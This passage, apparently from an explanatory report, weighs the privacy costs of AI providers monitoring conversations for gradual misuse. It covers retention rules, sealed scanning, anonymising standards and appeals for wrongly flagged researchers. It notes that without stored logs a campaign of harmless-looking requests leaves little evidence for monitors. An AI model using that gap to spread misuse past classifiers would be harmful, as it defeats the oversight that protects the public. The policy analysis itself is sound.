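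The provider would have no readable log of its own. If the customer kept the conversations, the provider could still build sealed software to search them for patterns and report a category, much as Private Safety Processing is meant to do. If nobody kept them, only the live classifiers would remain, and a campaign made of harmless-looking requests would leave almost no evidence.

OpenPCC, a proposed standard presented through the Cloud Security Alliance, goes further than OpenAI has announced. It is meant to hide inputs and outputs from every participant and keep users anonymous, on the principle that nobody can steal or subpoena text that was never stored. The provider could not link a person's requests across sessions, so a stateful monitor would have no account history to examine, and the provider would have no account to ban. Live classifiers could still block openly harmful requests.

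### The case against monitoring everybody

Monitoring for gradual misuse means examining many honest people's conversations to find a few dishonest users. If a provider used the two-stage detector illustrated in the previous section and kept flagged text for up to two years, as Anthropic may, 139 of every 140 conversations in that archive would be harmless. Staff would also be more likely to read these conversations than ones that weren't flagged.

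The DeepLearning.AI article adds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had disclosed the exact criteria for calling something unsafe. Users cannot tell what will be flagged, and the companies can change their definitions later. The companies could in principle use the same scans to look for political organising or contact with journalists. Nothing suggests that either does this, but a government that wanted such searches would find the records and software already in place. People who expect such searches may stop asking legitimate questions about subjects such as drugs, extremism or their own legal troubles.

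Consumers have the least protection. Anthropic does not offer zero data retention on its consumer plans, and OpenAI offers it to eligible businesses that use its API. A bank's analysts can therefore get more privacy than someone using a consumer plan to ask about a diagnosis or a criminal charge.

Moving the records to the customer also lets the employer read them. Under ordinary zero data retention, a company could choose not to log what its staff asked Claude. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, it must keep a month of those conversations, and it decides who may read them. An employee who asked Claude how to report misconduct at work might reasonably worry that the employer would see the conversation.

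DeepLearning.AI prefers the rule it expects cloud companies to follow, which is to look at customers' data only after a warrant, court order or other predictable legal process. This would prevent most arbitrary reading and still allow an investigation when someone else, such as the police, raises a suspicion. But it would rule out searching for a campaign that nobody yet suspects, and a warrant is of little use if nobody kept the records.

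These objections apply more strongly to some forms of monitoring than others. Software that scans text for a month and then deletes it exposes people less than a two-year archive that staff can open. Monitoring is also easier to justify for the few models that could help with a mass-casualty weapon than for every chatbot. Anthropic's rule partly reflects this distinction, since it covers only Mythos-class models. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* notes that the company exempted its latest Opus model.

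### What can a wrongly flagged researcher do?

Frequent flags lead to refused requests for virologists and security testers. They also mean that unpublished results, or details of flaws a client has not yet repaired, are stored longer and read more closely.

A researcher's options depend on how they access the model. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a researcher can explain the work to a colleague in the employer's security team, who can close the case without showing the conversation to Anthropic. But the colleague may know little virology and may find it safer to stop the project than to defend it.

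A customer using OpenAI's Private Safety Processing can investigate an alert in its own records, and can choose to send OpenAI the relevant information to appeal or to show that the activity was legitimate. Researchers may therefore have to reveal confidential work to clear themselves, and the customer, usually their employer, decides whether to share it. Without records, though, a researcher wrongly banned because of a classifier's score would have no conversation to cite as evidence.

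People with individual accounts can appeal against a ban, but they can't appeal against a decision they don't know about. If a monitor silently flags a conversation and no refusal or ban follows, the user can't appeal, even if a reviewer has read the conversation.

Vetted access, such as Anthropic's for security professionals and biologists, lets researchers explain themselves once, in advance, instead of after every flag. Applicants give up some privacy by disclosing who they are and what they work on. They also remain subject to monitoring, because Anthropic's 30-day rule covers Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations can use.
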